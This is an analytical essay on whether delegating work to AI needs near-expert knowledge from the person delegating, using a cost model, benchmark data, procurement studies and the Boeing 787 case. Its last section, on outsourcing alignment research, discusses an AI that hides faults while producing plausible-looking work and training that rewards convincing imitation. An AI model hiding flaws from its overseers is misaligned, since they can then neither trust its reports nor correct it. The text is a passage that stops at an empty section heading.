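# Does needing near-expertise to specify a task erode the value of delegating it to AI?

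## The argument that stating a task well takes an expert

People have long delegated tasks to employees, contractors and professionals, and now that AI systems can work for hours on a single request, people delegate to them too. The person or body that delegates a task is the principal, and whatever the principal states about the desired result (the goal, the inputs, the limits, how to tell a good result from a bad one) is the specification. AI works quickly and cheaply, but the principal still has to say what to make and judge whether it came out right, which may be slow and expensive. If doing so takes most of what an expert knows, delegating the task may save much less than the AI's speed suggests.

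A person who wears glasses might ask experts whether to get laser eye surgery because she cannot weigh the medical evidence herself. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk from the research organisation Ought, describes two experts' replies to such a question. One says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. The other says yes, because within ten years the surgery makes up for the money and time it takes. She does not know enough about the surgery or the experts to choose between them. She cannot check either answer, and she also never said how much safety and money matter to her, which left each expert free to decide what to prioritise. She might have said that even a small chance of lasting dry eyes would put her off, if she had known that dry eyes are one of the risks.

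Her predicament generalises into an argument against delegating anything one could not do oneself:

1. A good result needs a good specification.
2. A good specification needs most of an expert's knowledge (near-expertise, for short).
3. Gaining that knowledge is most of the cost of doing the work.
4. So delegation saves little.

Stated without qualification, the argument is too strong, because many people get useful work out of colleagues whose jobs they could not do. Still, it has serious defenders for particular kinds of work. One is Wentworth (2023), who argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that the best client is also an expert. The interesting question is which premise fails, and when.

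The first premise holds only to the extent that the person delegating wants something specific. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, gives an example in *Management as AI superpower*, a January 2026 post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for an original adventure game in the style of the 1980s. It made the whole game, including pictures, from one paragraph of instructions, then tested it and put it online after two more prompts. He says he was content with the result because he needed nothing specific. Even so, his request named a publisher's house style, a graphics standard and a text parser, details that someone who had never played such a game would not have included.

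The second premise carries most of the weight, and whether it is true depends on what "an expert's knowledge" includes.

### Five things a principal may need to know

The first is the goal. The woman with glasses wants to see well without them, and she, not the surgeon, is the authority on that. Next come the constraints. Some are personal, such as her budget and the two weeks she can take off work, and others belong to the field, such as a cornea too thin for the operation. She also needs acceptance criteria, which are the standards for telling a good result from a bad one. She needs some idea of what is possible, so that she knows which procedures to ask about and which promises no surgeon could keep. The last is method knowledge, which here means knowing how to find and weigh clinical studies.

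The method is the only part of a task that the principal can clearly leave to the AI. Mollick collected the questions that good delegation documents answer across trades, from the software industry's requirements documents to the orders of the US Marines. The questions are about what the work is for, where the delegated authority ends, what "done" looks like, which outputs the principal needs along the way and at the end, and what to check before reporting back. None of them is about how to do the work. If the list is complete, the principal can delegate well without the skill that takes experts the most effort to acquire.

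The list doesn't cover what is possible, though, and acceptance criteria can be harder to supply than it suggests. Ought separates closed tasks, where anyone can check success (who won a game of Go, whether revenue rose), from open-ended ones, where defining success is a large part of the job. To design a great board game, one has to decide what makes a board game great. A task may lack ready criteria because it is subjective or because it is hard to verify, and *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), lists these as separate features. Whether a logo is compelling is a matter of preference, so the principal has to look at drafts and react to them, which takes patience but no training. Open-ended research is hard to verify, and judging the result takes costly, labour-intensive oversight. The argument depends on tasks that are hard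 to verify, because what is missing in subjective tasks, though they are awkward to delegate, is knowledge of the principal's own preferences. An AI system can even draw out some of that knowledge by asking questions before it starts.

The second premise is further supported by the fact that acceptance criteria often come from knowing how the work is done. An accountant asks whether the totals reconcile because she has seen totals that did not. Someone who has never done a piece of work does not know how it usually goes wrong, and so leaves out of the specification the conditions that would have ruled out those failures. How often this happens and how much learning it takes to avoid it vary from task to task, so it is better to treat both as quantities than to argue about them in general.

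### What delegating costs and saves

Let *K* be the hours it takes to learn the field and *H* the hours one task takes a person who has learned it. The principal expects to need *n* similar tasks done. Each takes *S* hours to specify and *E* hours to verify, which means checking the result. Let *f* be the knowledge share, the fraction of an expert's learning that the principal needs to specify and judge the task.

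Someone who learns the field and does everything alone spends *K* + *nH* hours, which is *K/n* + *H* per task. Someone who delegates spends *fK* hours on learning and then *S* + *E* on each task, which is *fK/n* + *S* + *E* per task. If the AI succeeds, the saving per task is the difference:

(1 − *f*)*K/n* + *H* − *S* − *E*

The second premise amounts to *f* being close to 1, and the third to *K/n* being large compared with *H*.

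Suppose a shop owner wants a program to control her stock. Learning to write it would take her 400 hours, and writing it 40 more. Specifying it for an AI would take 3 hours, and checking the result 5. If she needs everything a programmer knows to specify and check the program (*f* = 1), and she only ever wants one, delegating saves her 32 hours out of 440, which is close to what the argument concludes. But if she needs only four fifths of a programmer's learning, which is still near-expertise by any ordinary standard, she saves 112 hours, over three times as much. And if she needs all of it but wants ten programs over the years, she saves 32 hours out of 80 on each, with the learning time spread across them.

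| Share of hours saved | 1 task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 1 | 7% | 40% | 73% |
| *f* = 0.8 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| *f* = 0.2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The pattern arises because the share saved is a weighted average of the fraction of learning avoided, 1 − *f*, and the fraction of the doing avoided, (*H* − *S* − *E*)/*H*, with weights *K/n* and *H*. The second fraction is 80% in the shop owner's case. When an outsider has only one task, learning makes up most of the work, so the share saved depends mostly on *f*. Over a hundred tasks, learning adds little to each one, and the AI saves most of the work whether or not the person delegating had to become an expert first. The third premise therefore fails for anyone with a steady supply of similar work, even if the second is true.

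### When the principal is already an expert

For a principal who has already learned the field, *K* is spent and drops out. What matters then is how often the AI delivers. Let *p* be the chance of an acceptable result, and suppose that the expert does the task by hand whenever the AI fails. She spends *S* + *E* every time and *H* again in a fraction 1 − *p* of cases, where without the AI she would have spent *H* every time. On average she saves

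*pH* − *S* − *E*

and delegation pays as soon as *p* exceeds (*S* + *E*)/*H*. On the shop owner's figures that would be one success in five. For a task that takes an hour by hand and half an hour to check, the AI must succeed more than half the time before the expert has written a word of specification.

Mollick's "equation of agentic work" has the same three ingredients, which he calls human baseline time (*H*), probability of success (*p*) and AI process time (*S* and *E* together, plus any waiting). He took his numbers from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals compared the results of AI models and human experts without knowing which was which. The human work took seven hours on average. Mollick put checking at one hour and the chance of success at 72%, the rate at which GPT-5.2,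 then OpenAI's newest model, tied with or beat the human expert. That gives 0.72 × 7 − 1, or about four hours saved. He reports about three hours once prompting is counted. He does not say how long prompting takes, but an hour would account for the difference.

These figures date from January 2026, and several are uncertain. In Patwardhan and colleagues' data, the tasks took 404 minutes on average and graders took 109 minutes to review a result. At a 72% success rate, that saves 182 minutes, again about three hours, but this time with nothing allowed for writing the specification. If that takes an hour, the saving falls to two hours. The success rate has also changed. In the original paper, GPT-5's rate of outright wins, excluding ties, was 39%, which saves an expert about three quarters of an hour per task. By April 2026, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini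 3.1 Pro*, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on the same benchmark, which raises the 182 minutes to 234.

Better models cannot increase the saving much further. Even with a perfect and instantaneous AI, the expert still spends 109 minutes on review, which limits the saving to 295 minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, expresses this limit as a ceiling on the speed-up, which can never exceed *H* divided by the time spent specifying, waiting and checking. For GPT-5 on these tasks the ceiling is about 3.6, however good its output. As *p* approaches 1, the only time left is the time the principal spends on their own share of the work.

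GDPval also provides little evidence about the second premise, because experts wrote all of its requests. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and each task went through about five rounds of human review. Nobody counted the hours that went into the specifications. A side experiment hints at what happens when requests are less detailed. The researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the context. But the cuts removed method, criteria and background all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of these losses hurt the model's performance.

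GDPx, a newer benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, goes further in the same direction. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes how AI agents have to find the relevant facts in a simulated workplace, which in one task is a mock private equity deal with about 2,000 files. The best model passed 12% of the tasks, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The tasks are also longer and harder than GDPval's, so the missing context explains only part of the drop, and perhaps a small part. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a *p* of 72% or 85% applies to requests that no expert has prepared.

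### Failures that nobody notices

The calculation so far assumes that the check catches every failure, but it will miss some. Let *u* be the chance that a result is bad but passes the check, and *L* the hours needed later to repair the damage. An unnoticed failure saves the expert the *H* hours of redoing the task, because she doesn't know she should, but adds *L* hours of repair. The average saving therefore changes by *u*(*H* − *L*), which is a loss whenever repairing the damage takes longer than redoing the task.

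Such failures are treacherous because they spare *H*, so they look like successes when only time is measured. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page financial brief that would take ninety minutes by hand. One checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The same pattern appears in an experiment that Lijo reanalyses, in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved eleven and a half minutes per attempt but gave about one more wrong answer in every four attempts, so the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer could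 later be found and undone in less than about 47 minutes.

How much this matters in Mollick's case depends on the share of failures that get past the reviewer, which nobody has measured. His example is a seven-hour task with an hour each for specifying and checking. If an unnoticed failure loses the expert forty hours (an invented figure) and she catches four failures in five, her saving falls from three hours to 1.2. If she catches only half, she loses 1.6 hours per delegated task with the same AI. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their time estimates do not account for catastrophic mistakes. Graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, with examples such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

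The share that gets caught depends in turn on what the principal knows, so I need to amend the cost model, which has treated *p*, *E* and *u* as fixed while *f* varied.

Mollick notes in One Useful Thing that an expert writes better instructions for AI, sees sooner when something is wrong and corrects it more effectively.

Lijo's model of checking puts rough numbers on this. In the model, a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find an error if there is one. How long she should keep looking depends on κ, and on how her checking time compares with the time a missed error would take to deal with. Lijo's illustrative figures are ten minutes to repair an error found and ten hours to deal with one missed. With those figures and an AI whose drafts are wrong 28% of the time, a reviewer with a κ of 5 minutes should check for about 17 minutes and will let an error through in 0.85% of cases. A less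 knowledgeable reviewer with a κ of 20 minutes should check for 42 minutes and will still let an error through in 3.4% of cases. She misses four times as many errors despite checking for more than twice as long, even though she divides her time sensibly. The model understates her disadvantage because it assumes that anyone will eventually find any error, whereas an outsider will never see some errors however long she looks.

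It also matters whether the principal knows how often the AI is wrong. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, so the results are only suggestive about people. When the prompt gave the drafts' error rate as 3% but the true rate was 30%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the prompt gave the true rate. A wrong figure survived review in 22.5% of briefs with the false rate in the prompt, and in none with the true rate.

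Small differences in the ability to check can have large effects. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how often to delegate and how carefully to verify. For any given level of care, the worker's benefit is linear in the amount delegated, so the best choice is always to delegate everything or nothing. A slight change in the worker's ability to detect errors can therefore shift the best choice from doing the work by hand to delegating it, or from delegating with checks to delegating without them. Two workers of nearly equal skill may choose differently, and one of them may leave the employer worse off than before the AI arrived, even though both chose rationally by their own lights. In this model, catching an error has value only because the worker can then do the task herself. A principal who doesn't know how to do the task would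 have to ask again, reject the result or learn the rest of what the task requires.

Raising *f* from 0.2 to 0.3 would take the shop owner 40 hours. For a single program, that is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 40 hours of expected trouble, but over ten programs it only has to prevent more than four hours on each. The amount worth learning therefore usually falls between nothing and everything an expert knows, and it rises with the number of tasks and the damage a hidden failure can do.

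### Doing it oneself, hiring someone or going without

All of these savings are relative to doing the work oneself, but most people who ask an AI for something they could not do never planned to do it themselves. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on what they would have done instead. Without AI, the shop owner would have hired a programmer or kept using her notebook rather than spend 400 hours learning to program.

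When the alternative is going without, there is no labour to save, and delegation is worthwhile if the result, after allowing for failures, is worth more than the effort of learning, specifying and checking. For example, Mollick gave a class at his university, many of them executives and doctors studying for a business degree while working, four days to create a startup with AI tools. Few had ever coded, but most of their prototypes had a working core feature, and he judged the results to be an order of magnitude further along than what earlier classes had managed in a semester. That is a teacher's estimate without a control group, and he adds that only a couple were fully operational products. Still, most of these students would otherwise have had no prototype. They also fit the division of knowledge above rather well, since from their jobs they knew the ends, the constraints and what a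 good financial model or medical report looks like, but they lacked the method.

The comparison changes again when the alternative is hiring a human expert, because the expert needs a specification too. The woman who cannot tell an AI how she weighs dry eyes against money cannot tell a surgeon either. She must learn the same things to ask either one, and to that extent *fK/n* cancels. Some of the checking cancels too. Patwardhan and colleagues count review time for the AI's work but not for the human's, though they concede that someone would commonly review the human's work as well. Using the AI still saves the human expert's fee, which at median wages came to $361 for an average task, against $86 for an expert's review.

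The cancelling is incomplete if people can give a human a looser specification than an AI. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to specify the same long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. For the colleague, they wrote down the purpose and left the method open. For the AI, they wrote rigid, exhaustive instructions with steps, criteria, background material and compulsory check-ins. One participant's AI version contained everything in the human version plus about a page of rules. Participants expected a colleague to infer what was left unsaid and to know the trade already, since that was why they had hired the person. If the participants are right, delegating to AI requires a larger *S* and perhaps a larger *f*, because a principal who spells out the steps is supplying method knowledge.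 However, they never ran the specifications, so the study records only what experienced users believe AI systems need, and those beliefs may be out of date.

A human may also be cheaper where mistakes are grave. Tomašev and colleagues point out that in critical domains, monitoring an AI rigorously enough can cost more than the AI's lower fee saves.

The essayist Gwern offers a test that separates these costs from the AI's ability. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, he suggests that anyone who cannot find a use for AI should ask of a task, "could you outsource it to a human being who worked for free?" If the answer is no, the AI's lack of intelligence cannot be the explanation, since the imagined helper is as intelligent as a person. In the cost model, the test removes the fee but leaves the principal's own *fK/n*, *S* and *E*. To make the test vivid, he proposes emailing oneself as though writing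 to a capable assistant with amnesia, and seeing how much one has to explain.

His own example is a short essay on why cats bite people who are stroking them, which took him an hour or two to write. He estimated that the models of 2024 added less than 5% of its value. He thought they could probably have written it, given his notes, his earlier essays on cats, his style and the formatting conventions of his website, but supplying all that through a chat window would have taken longer than writing the piece. Gwern is as expert as anyone could be in what a Gwern essay should be like, so he had spent *K* long before and *f* didn't matter. Delegation failed because *S* was large compared with *H*. Further learning by the principal wouldn't help in such a case, but giving the AI access to the files would.

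The answer to the test can therefore be "no" for reasons unrelated to the second premise. A "yes" is more informative about that premise. If a free human expert would be a real help to someone who does not know the field, that person can already say enough, and judge enough, for delegation to pay off. Whether an AI can take the expert's place depends on *p*, on *u* and on how much more explanation the AI needs.

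## Buying work from human experts: nuclear operators and public purchasers

Organisations regularly buy work they could not do themselves, and some have had to set out in writing how much they must know to buy it safely. Nuclear operators are a good example because a bad result can be disastrous and they cannot pass the responsibility to a contractor. In Britain, the company that holds a site's nuclear licence stays accountable for safety there, whoever does the work.

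### What a nuclear operator has to know

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, expects operators to be "intelligent customers" for any work they buy that could affect nuclear safety. According to *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), ONR's guide for its inspectors, this means the operator must understand where and when it needs work done, specify that work, set suitable standards for it, supervise it, and then review and accept the result.

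One of the guide's examples is the safety case, the argument and evidence that a plant is safe to run. Under the guide, an operator that hires contractors to write one must be able to tell whether they are qualified, whether their method is appropriate and whether they have used the right data and assumptions. The operator must also understand the limits of their analysis, challenge it, and take the lead in presenting the arguments to the regulator. But it does not need to know enough to do the detailed analysis itself.

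So even here, the knowledge share *f* is below 1, though probably not far below. Someone who can tell a sound method from an unsound one, and a safe assumption from a risky one, has learned much of what the analyst knows and mainly lacks practice. The premise that a good specification takes near-expertise therefore looks roughly right for safety cases. Operators still buy the work, which can make sense under the cost model because a plant runs for decades and the operator spreads the cost of learning over many contracts.

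The guide also makes the standard easier to meet by applying it to the organisation as a whole, so several members of staff can hold the knowledge between them. The depth of supervision can vary with the hazard and the contractor's track record. At a new power station, the firm that designed the reactor may hold most of the knowledge about it at first, and the operator has to build up its own as the project moves towards operation. At each stage, the operator needs enough knowledge to oversee the current work, which is less than it will eventually need.

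All this is a regulator's judgement of what is prudent. The guide lists accidents and troubled projects to which decisions about contractors contributed, including the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 and the construction of the Flamanville and Olkiluoto reactors. But we can't tell from a list of failures how much better knowledgeable buyers do. We would need to compare many purchases by buyers with different levels of competence.

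### Measuring the buyer's competence

*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) covers 122,533 contracts from 96 US federal bureaus, all awarded and completed between 2010 and 2015. The contracts were for services and construction, which are harder to specify than standard goods. On average, a contract was initially set at $532,000 and 244 days but ended up costing $892,000 and taking 486 days, although about half the contracts had no cost overrun or delay.

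The researchers measured a bureau's competence with a survey that asks federal employees to rate the overall quality of their work unit's work. Ratings were highest at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and lowest at the Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs. Even so, contracts overran by more at the two highest-rated agencies, probably because competent agencies buy more difficult things.

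The researchers separated the effect of competence from the effect of project choice in two steps. They first compared contracts within the same agency and category of purchase, allowing for the initial price and duration, the year and the state, and found that competence helped a little. But a good bureau might still take on the harder projects within a category, so they also looked at employee deaths. One measure was whether at least one of a bureau's relatively young and well-paid white-collar employees had died that year. The other was whether any of its white-collar staff had died in the state where the contract was carried out. A death makes a bureau work less well but should not make its projects harder, so if contracts go worse where deaths have lowered a bureau's ratings, project difficulty is not the cause.

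The estimated effect on costs was about seven times larger by this method. An increase in competence of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average bureau and one more competent than five in six, cut cost overruns by 29% and delays by 23%. It also cut renegotiations by 1.3 per contract, or about half. If every bureau had been as competent as NASA's Glenn Research Center, which ranks at the 90th percentile, the government would have saved $14.7 billion over the period, a third of all the cost overruns in the sample.

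I would treat these figures as rough. Large bureaus are more likely to lose someone in any given year, and 91% of the contracts came from bureaus that had lost at least one of the younger, well-paid employees. The main estimates control for how much a bureau buys but apparently not for how many people it employs, so some of the effect attributed to competence may be due to bureau size. When the researchers compared each bureau only with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to competence changing little within a bureau over a few years.

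It is also unclear how much of this competence is knowledge. Of the survey's other questions, the one about cooperation between colleagues tracked competence most closely, and it alone accounted for 83% of the variation in competence between bureaus. The question about recruiting people with the right skills added much less. Decarolis and colleagues present this as suggestive, and it fits purchases that need engineers, lawyers and managers to work together. One person instructing an AI has no team to coordinate, so part of the effect may not carry over.

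Two other results bear more directly on specification. Deaths did more harm before the contract was awarded, while the bureau was drawing up the tender, than during the work. Competence also mattered more in bureaus that bought more complex things. We would expect both results if a good outcome depends on a good specification.

A buyer also needs time. *Buyers' Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes* (Giuffrida and Raiteri, 2022) used unexpected retirements among contracting officers to study research contracts at the US Air Force Research Lab. With the budget and the number of purchases unchanged, one more officer made a contract 2.5 percentage points more likely to produce patents. An extra officer gives the others more hours for each contract but doesn't teach them anything, so in the cost model this is evidence about *S* and *E*, the hours spent specifying and checking, rather than about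 *f*.

### Contracts that leave the design unfinished

Decarolis and colleagues count renegotiations against a bureau because haggling is expensive. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2004) found that the cost of changing highway repair contracts after the award significantly affected what contractors bid. Decarolis and colleagues cite the same team's later estimate that this cost is 8 to 14% of the winning bid. But avoiding all changes would require foreseeing everything, which is also expensive.

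*Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models the buyer's choice between these costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor keeps any savings and so has a reason to work economically, but every design change requires a new negotiation. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs plus a fee, so changes are easy but the contractor has little reason to save money. A fixed price therefore suits a design complete enough that changes will be rare, but such a design costs more for a complex project. The model predicts that buyers will pay for a complete design and fix the price when the work is simple, and will use a less complete design and a cost-plus contract when it is complex.

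As an invented example, suppose a warehouse and a hospital each cost 100 to build at a fixed price and 110 on cost-plus terms. A full design costs 4 for the warehouse and 15 for the hospital, and a sketch costs 1 for the warehouse and 3 for the hospital. Renegotiating a fixed-price contract costs 20. Renegotiation is certain if the contract was based on a sketch and has a one in ten chance if it was based on a full design.

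| Total cost to the buyer | Warehouse | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Full design, fixed price | 106 | 117 |
| Sketch, fixed price | 121 | 123 |
| Sketch, cost-plus | 111 | 113 |

The warehouse is cheapest to buy with a full design. The hospital is cheapest with a sketch and cost-plus terms, because specifying everything in advance, though possible, would have cost the buyer more than it saved.

A full specification in advance is therefore only one way to get a good result. The argument against delegation starts from the premise that a good result needs a good specification, but this may be true only of the specification the buyer has by the end of the work. Being able to refine the specification along the way helps a buyer who cannot yet say what she wants but will recognise a problem when she sees it. It helps much less if she cannot tell that a half-finished result is going wrong, because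 she may then need as much knowledge during the work as she would have needed to write a full specification at the start.

Changing one's mind is much easier with an AI than with a builder, because asking for another draft doesn't mean renegotiating a contract or a price. Bajari and Tadelis's reasoning therefore favours starting with a sketch and correcting it, even for fairly simple tasks. This works less well when the principal has little time to check each new draft, or when the work can't be undone, such as an email sent to a thousand customers.

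### Boeing and its suppliers

A company can also avoid renegotiation by doing the work itself. Hart-Smith (2001), in *Out-Sourced Profits*, urged Boeing to keep more of its work in-house, partly for this reason. He was one of the company's most eminent engineers, an expert on the joints in aircraft structures, and he presented the paper at an internal symposium. Much of it is about profits and accounting, but it also contains an industrial version of the argument against delegation.

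Hart-Smith says that work sent to a supplier needs a more complete and precise specification than work done in-house, where engineers can fill gaps and make improvements without bringing in lawyers. He asks where the skill to write such specifications will come from if a company no longer makes anything its engineers could learn from. He recommends keeping enough production in-house for future engineers to learn that skill.

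His question exposes a gap in the cost model, which assumes that an expert incurs the cost of learning, *K*, only once and keeps the knowledge for good. If expertise fades without practice, or is lost when experts retire, then delegating everything slowly destroys the ability to delegate well. The loss is also hard to see in the accounts. Hart-Smith says that companies record what they spend on writing specifications, inspecting parts and helping suppliers out of trouble as overhead on whatever work they still do themselves. That work then looks expensive, which seems to justify outsourcing it as well.

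Hart-Smith doesn't object to all outsourcing. Engines and avionics make up about half the cost of a large aircraft, and he accepts that aircraft manufacturers can no longer make them. He even considers the conditions ideal, with a few specialist firms that compete, produce on a large scale and keep enough experts together. Boeing can buy an engine, so specifying something doesn't always require the experience of making it. This is presumably because an aircraft is partly a modular goal, one that splits into parts whose requirements can be stated without knowing how each part works inside. A buyer can state an engine's thrust, weight, fuel consumption and mounting points without knowing how to design a turbine blade. Fuselage sections are harder to separate in this way. Hart-Smith describes sections that would not fit together in final assembly because earlier steps had used up all the permitted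 error.

Boeing went on to outsource more. The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003) reported that outside firms already did about 64% of the work on its existing models, by value, and that the share would probably rise for its next aircraft, which became the 787. Suppliers across the industry were now designing whole systems instead of making parts to Boeing's specifications. A Boeing vice president expected the new aircraft's development to need half as many engineers as the 777's. A Wall Street analyst dismissed Hart-Smith's paper as "more of a rant than anything".

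The 787's wings came from Japan and its doors from France, and the Los Angeles Times (2008) found that Boeing did little besides final assembly at its Everett plant. Some of the suppliers' pieces did not fit together, according to a newspaper column quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review. The programme ran nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget, according to *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, an essay on delegating to AI agents by the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026). Jim Albaugh, by then the head of Boeing's airliner business, conceded that Hart-Smith's paper had been "pretty prescient", according to a blog post, *More on Boeing's 787 design process* (2013).

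The 787 bears out Hart-Smith's warning that the cost of making suppliers' work fit together can cancel out the savings. The cause is less clear. Boeing itself blamed too much outsourcing combined with too many other innovations, Spinellis notes, and no 787 was built in-house for comparison. A reader commenting on Organizations and Markets' *Does Boeing Have an Outsourcing Problem?* (2013) blames the contracts for spreading the risk so widely that each supplier bore little of the cost of its own delays. The commenter adds that a badly managed internal programme could have failed the same way.

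Hart-Smith's claim about specification has the least support. Boeing chose to let suppliers design large parts of the aircraft and planned for fewer in-house engineers. Its engineers may have known how to specify and supervise the work but not been given the job or the time to do it.

### What clients rely on besides knowledge

Most people who hire experts know far less about the work than a nuclear operator does. Someone who has laser eye surgery relies on the surgeon's licence, the possibility of suing him, his reputation and perhaps a second opinion. In the cost model, a licence makes success more likely. Liability makes the surgeon pay for some of the damage if he fails, which gives him a reason to be careful, and his reputation gives him another. A second opinion may catch a mistake that the patient would miss. These safeguards mostly help the patient judge the work, but some also help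 her specify it. Surgeons in many countries must explain the main risks before a patient consents, so a patient who had never heard of lasting dry eyes would learn to weigh that risk.

For nuclear operators, such safeguards supplement knowledge but do not replace it. ONR wants a contractor's staff to be as well qualified as the operator's own would be, and it allows the operator to bring in outside experts to help confirm that work meets the specification, but the operator must still be an intelligent customer. The American results are similar. Federal bureaus can penalise late contractors and check their past performance, yet the bureau's own competence seems to make a large difference. Decarolis and colleagues could not observe the penalties or the performance scores, so nobody can tell from their data how much worse an ignorant buyer would do without them.

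Safeguards can also fail when nobody in charge understands the work. Spinellis's example is Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 after one of its traders, Nick Leeson, ran up huge losses. Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that processed the trades, which let him conceal his losses, and the risk to his career and reputation didn't deter him. The inquiry found that management had failed to understand what he was doing, separate the two jobs or act on warnings.

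An AI system lacks some of these safeguards and has weaker forms of others. It has no professional licence for a regulator to revoke. Nobody can sue it, so an injured client has to pursue the company that made or supplied it, or a professional who relied on it, and may not succeed. An AI model can have a reputation, and benchmarks may make that reputation better documented than a surgeon's. But Spinellis points out that suppliers can change a model's behaviour without telling anyone, in which case its record partly describes a different system.

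Spinellis also describes informal safeguards that people take for granted. An employer gives a new employee more responsibility as he proves himself. People have learned to notice evasion and inexperience in one another, but have much less practice spotting fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise. A conscientious employee may also question an instruction that is formally correct but makes no sense for the organisation, which Spinellis thinks AI agents often fail to do. If he is right, a bad specification is more dangerous when given to an AI than to a human expert, who might send it back.

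Second opinions are the one safeguard that AI makes cheaper, because asking another model costs almost nothing, while another surgeon charges a fee. However, models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of two surgeons who trained and practised separately. If the models' answers differ, the client has to choose between them, which is hard for anyone who cannot tell a real expert from a convincing imitation.

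Spinellis advises against delegating important work to AI if nobody in the organisation can judge its quality. An organisation without such a person can sometimes hire one. For example, a lawyer can review a contract drafted by AI and take responsibility for it. The lawyer brings a licence, liability and a reputation as well as knowledge, and the client pays the lawyer for the review but not for the drafting.

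## Handing alignment research to AI

An organisation that cannot judge an AI's work can hire someone who can, if such a person exists. That is doubtful in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. The hardest part concerns systems far more capable than the people overseeing them, and nobody has much experience with those. AI companies still hope to hand much of this research to AI, since human researchers are few and slow. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the people giving the instructions are the weak point of this plan.

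### The client who wanted seven red lines

His essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* starts from a comedy video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and others in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, because green ink doesn't make red lines and a flat sheet can't hold more than two mutually perpendicular lines. The client hears him out and concludes that the job is possible in principle.

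When a client's request includes nonsense, an honest expert who sees what the client really needs might ignore the nonsense and deliver that. But he might also misjudge the client's preferences, or both might wrongly believe they had understood each other. A less honest expert can supply something that looks right and hide its faults, and will probably profit from doing so. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle whenever people delegate intellectual work they could not do themselves. Most plans for automating alignment research try to make the AI a better expert, which does not address the client's ignorance.

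Wentworth illustrates this with an older kind of language model, which only continued the text it was given. Someone asks the model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed, and it answers with words likely to follow such a question on the internet. A colleague uses tools to inspect the model's workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting text. Their boss concludes that it can't be trying to deceive them, and so trusts the answer. The check for deception is sound, but nobody has asked whether the answer has anything to do with the plan. Wentworth guesses that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

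Wentworth adds that the video is too optimistic in one respect, because the client already has a real expert in the room. A client that ignorant is at least as likely to hire someone equally confused, or someone happy to hide problems, as a real expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who observed that a manager without taste cannot recognise a good designer, since he can't judge a portfolio and awards mostly follow fashion. With AI, the equivalent of hiring is deciding which behaviour to encourage. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters who can't tell expert reasoning from a convincing imitation will reward both. The client's ignorance can therefore lower the chance of a good result before anyone has written a specification.

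Such a client also can't rely on correcting drafts to make up for a poor specification. In all of Wentworth's examples, the client believes the work went well, so he sees nothing to correct. In the cost model, the chance *u* that a bad result passes the check is high. The damage *L* could also be irreparable if people rely on the research to build a system they can't control.

Wentworth considers whether better interfaces could prevent such mistakes. In his example, a bomber's pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever sat beside an identical one for the flaps. A small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem. But whoever adds the wheel has to know which mistake to prevent, so an interface for alignment research needs a designer who is an alignment expert or works closely with one. Interfaces also help less when a person can't understand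 one idea without first learning several others. Still, one expert designer can serve thousands of users, which is much less demanding than needing every user to be an expert, although even one alignment expert may be hard to find.

Wentworth would prefer the client to be an expert, but he concedes that partial knowledge helps, because clients usually do better when they understand somewhat more. Where a little knowledge does harm, he mostly blames overconfidence. His position is milder than the premise that a good specification takes near-expertise, since on his view there is no threshold below which delegation is useless. He advises people who hope to outsource alignment to learn more about it themselves, especially about the failures to expect in systems much more capable than today's. He thinks this will achieve more than improving the AI, but he has no measurements to compare the two.

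### Is checking easier than producing?

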